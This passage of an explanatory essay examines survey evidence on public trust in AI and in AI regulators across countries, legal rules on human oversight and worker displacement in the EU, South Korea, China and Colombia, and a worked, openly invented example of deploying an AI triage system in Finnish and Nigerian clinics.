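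Good results are possible in poorer countries when developers adapt a system to local work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The share of patients who later reported feeling better did not clearly differ between the two groups. Clinicians used the software themselves and made the final decisions, so the study didn't test how safely patients could describe their own symptoms to it.

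High trust combined with weaker performance would lead people to rely on AI too much, and several of the most trusting countries have many speakers of languages in which AI has had less training. But the high Nigerian figure for trust comes from an online panel of mostly graduates. Graduates can often use AI in English, while a farmer who speaks only Hausa is more exposed to the system's mistakes and less likely to be on the panel. Nobody can tell from the existing surveys whether he trusts AI too much. To find out, researchers would need to measure his trust and the system's accuracy on the same task.

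### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Most patients cannot check a system's accuracy themselves, so they depend on someone else to do it. Poushter and colleagues found that a median of 55 per cent of people in 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece, at 22 per cent. In an Ipsos survey from the same spring, which Stanford HAI includes in its 2026 index, an average of 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31 per cent in the United States to 81 per cent in Singapore.

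The two surveys agree closely on average, but not on particular countries:

| Country | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter and colleagues) | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos, in Stanford HAI) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 65% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 76% |
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| Canada | 64% | 40% |
| Hungary | 56% | 33% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
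| Argentina | 33% | 61% |

The Indian gap could come from the samples, since Pew's covered the general population, while Ipsos's was more urban and better off. This is a less convincing explanation for Canada, where an online survey can reach most of the population. The wording probably matters more there. "Your country" can bring to mind courts, universities and civil servants, while "your government" suggests the politicians in power. A regulator can also be effective without being responsible, for example by enforcing a bad law efficiently. The United States came last in Ipsos's survey but sixth from last in Pew's, so the claim that Americans trust their government least on AI depends on the question and on which countries pollsters include. (Ipsos did not survey Greece.)

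These answers partly reflect politics. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Trust also varied with people's opinions of AI. Greeks who were mainly excited about AI were 35 percentage points more likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were mainly concerned.

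Pew also found that in 2025 a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. The News International reports that in 2026, across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the European Union. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who trusted China most.

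The 2025 and 2026 figures cover different sets of countries, so they do not show that trust in China rose by 16 points in a year. The 2025 median covered 25 countries, including many in Europe, where trust in China was low, while the 2026 figure covers only a few middle-income countries. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, puts the number of countries and regions in the comparison at 12. Some middle-income countries already trusted China in 2025, including Indonesia, where 64 per cent did.

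Some of the change may still be real. Miner (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, reports that opinions of China have recently improved while opinions of the United States have worsened. People who like a country are more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so answers about regulators may mostly reflect foreign policy. However, Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, describes a 2026 Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries in which China trailed the United States on trust, although most respondents saw it as ahead in AI capability. A government choosing whose rules to copy would learn little from these polls about which rules work.

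### Rules on replacing people

Some laws on replacing people with AI protect the patient, defendant or applicant whose case AI helps decide, while others protect the worker who used to decide it.

The European Union's AI Act belongs mainly to the first group. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, resist the tendency to rely on them automatically, and override or stop them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment has postponed the rules for most such uses until 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

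Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the duty of human oversight unchanged. Lawyers disagree about whether that was wise. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. Someone worried about automated triage might instead object that patients will wait longer for protection.

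South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare and hiring, to arrange human supervision and to explain the system's results as far as technically possible. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Neither this law nor the EU's AI Act gives nurses a right to keep their jobs, so a hospital could replace ten nurses with a system and one supervisor and still comply, provided the supervisor can really oversee the system.

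Chinese courts have dealt more directly with the displaced worker. A company in Hangzhou replaced a quality-control supervisor with AI and dismissed the employee. Chinese labour law allows dismissal when the "objective circumstances" behind a contract have changed greatly and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The court decided that a technical upgrade was the company's own choice and not such a circumstance, so it ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded 261,695 yuan, as reported in 新浪网's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026).

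The ruling does not stop a company from automating work, but it makes the company pay more of the cost. That may do little to reassure workers in a weak job market. China's leaders are themselves pushing companies to adopt AI, as Pak (2026) notes in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*. The law is also unsettled. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that such cases are increasing and that the Chinese government says it is working on comprehensive legislation.

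The rules for judges are more alike. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes. The EU's AI Act classes systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble says a human must make the final decision. In Colombia, a judge consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer should pay for an autistic child's treatment. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2024 that judges may use such tools but not let them replace their own reasoning.

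These three legal systems differ greatly, but all reserve the verdict for a person. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that people in all 20 countries surveyed feared AI judges more than AI in most other jobs. The agreement among lawmakers suggests that countries could agree on a few minimum standards even though their average levels of trust differ, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right.

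### Consulting people in many countries

Surveys suggest that disclosure could be one such minimum standard. In the Ipsos survey, 79 per cent of people thought that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and Stanford HAI describes this view as shared across all 30 countries. People who trust AI may still want it regulated. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 58 per cent of people worldwide preferred advancing science and medicine through AI to protecting affected industries through regulation. India, one of the countries most trusting of AI, was among the few where more people chose protection.

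Public consultations let people raise concerns that surveys do not ask about. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, a series in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online, comment, and vote on each other's comments. The organisers can then look for statements that people with very different backgrounds support. If patients in Kenya, Brazil and Japan all want to know who is responsible when AI gives bad medical advice, a developer has a good reason to make this clear everywhere.

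Such consultations can't measure national opinion. If a thousand people from 70 countries take part, the average is about 14 per country. Online recruitment also leaves out people without internet access, even though AI may affect them without their choosing to use it. And participants have no power unless someone has promised to act on what they say. Before a consultation begins, the company or government should publish which decisions are still open and commit to explaining why it rejects any recommendation.

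International consultation is best suited to deciding general rules, such as whether people should always be able to reach a human. Deciding whether a particular clinic should use a particular system requires asking the people who use that clinic about the arrangement they would actually get.

### A screening system in two countries

Suppose a company offers the same screening system to a city hospital in Finland and a rural clinic in northern Nigeria. At the Finnish hospital, a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The Nigerian clinic has no nurse to spare, so patients see the doctor in order of arrival. National surveys suggesting that Nigerians will welcome the system and Finns will not are a poor basis for deciding whether either site should use it.

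Both need a trial first. The system should rate patients without affecting their care, while doctors independently judge who was urgent. These invented results show how many urgent patients out of every 100 would wait too long under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Finland | Nigeria, English speakers | Nigeria, Hausa speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| AI alone | 10 | 10 | 30 |
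| Nurse assisted by AI | 5 | No nurse | No nurse |

In Finland, the system would help the nurse but would do slightly worse without her. The hospital has good reason to introduce it as an assistant, but no safety reason to replace her. If patients object even to assistance, the hospital should show them the results and let them choose. Their trust would be too low for this use of the system, though low trust would be justified if the hospital were planning to remove the nurse.

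The Nigerian decision is harder. If 70 per cent of urgent patients speak Hausa, AI alone would fail

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 30 = 24 in every 100 of them,

compared with 40 now. Both language groups would gain, but Hausa speakers would face three times the risk that English speakers do. They might also gain less than the trial suggests. Patients compete for the same doctor, so each English speaker whom the system moves up the queue makes someone else wait longer. The clinic therefore has to measure actual waiting times for each group after the system starts work, as well as the accuracy of its ratings.

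The comparison with 40 is also valid only if the alternative is no screening. If the system costs as much as a nurse's salary, the clinic should compare it with hiring a nurse. Companies that sell AI benefit from describing the alternative as no screening, and so may a health ministry that wants to avoid paying nurses.

The trial must include enough urgent patients from each group. With only 30 urgent Hausa speakers, a measured failure rate of 30 per cent could be wrong by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The trial should also count the patients whom the system wrongly rates as urgent, because a system could avoid missing any urgent patient by rating everyone urgent, which would make it useless.

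Both clinics then need to ask the people affected. The Nigerian clinic should interview patients in Hausa, including people who cannot read and people who rarely come to the clinic, and report their answers separately from those of English speakers. The Finnish clinic should take particular care to ask older patients who struggle with touchscreens. Staff in both places know where the system is likely to fail, but nurses who might lose their jobs have an interest in the result, as does the company. The clinics should include the real options and the error rates in their questions: "Would you rather see the doctor in order of arrival, or let this system decide who goes first, knowing that it overlooks about three in ten urgent patients who speak Hausa?"

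Going ahead in Nigeria would be justified if the system makes waiting safer for both groups than any alternative the clinic can afford, if informed patients from both groups accept it, and if the company commits to a date for improving its Hausa. Withholding the system for the sake of equality would leave more Hausa speakers waiting too long, which is a serious harm to accept for that goal. The objection that it is wrong to knowingly offer them a worse service is stronger if the company could fix the problem in a few months, because the clinic would then lose little by delaying and would keep its bargaining power.

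Patients also need to be able to refuse the system and have a person assess them instead, without going to the back of the queue. The Finnish hospital can keep a nurse at the desk. The Nigerian clinic could train a health worker to recognise a short list of danger signs, such as chest pain or difficulty breathing, and send those patients straight to the doctor whatever the system recommends. A telephone line to a nurse at a larger hospital could serve some of the other patients.

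An appeal has to work within minutes, because a patient with a heart attack can't wait for a written complaint to be processed. Anyone who feels worse, or thinks the rating is wrong, should be able to ask a person to reassess them without giving a technical reason. If 200 patients come each day, 5 per cent of them appeal and each reassessment takes 10 minutes, the clinic needs 100 minutes of staff time a day. Without that time, patients can't use their right to appeal. Someone outside the clinic should also review serious mistakes later, so that families can get compensation and the company has to correct the system.

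The law in both countries already supports this approach. The European Union's data protection rules and Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 give people rights against decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them, including the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. A clinic might try to avoid these duties by having an employee approve every rating. Managers can test whether the employee is really deciding by occasionally inserting a rating they know is wrong and seeing whether she catches it, under supervision so that no patient is harmed.

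Both clinics should decide in advance when they would stop, for example if more than a set number of urgent patients in either language group wait too long in a month. They should repeat the trial whenever the company updates the model, since a new version can be worse in Hausa even if it is better in English.
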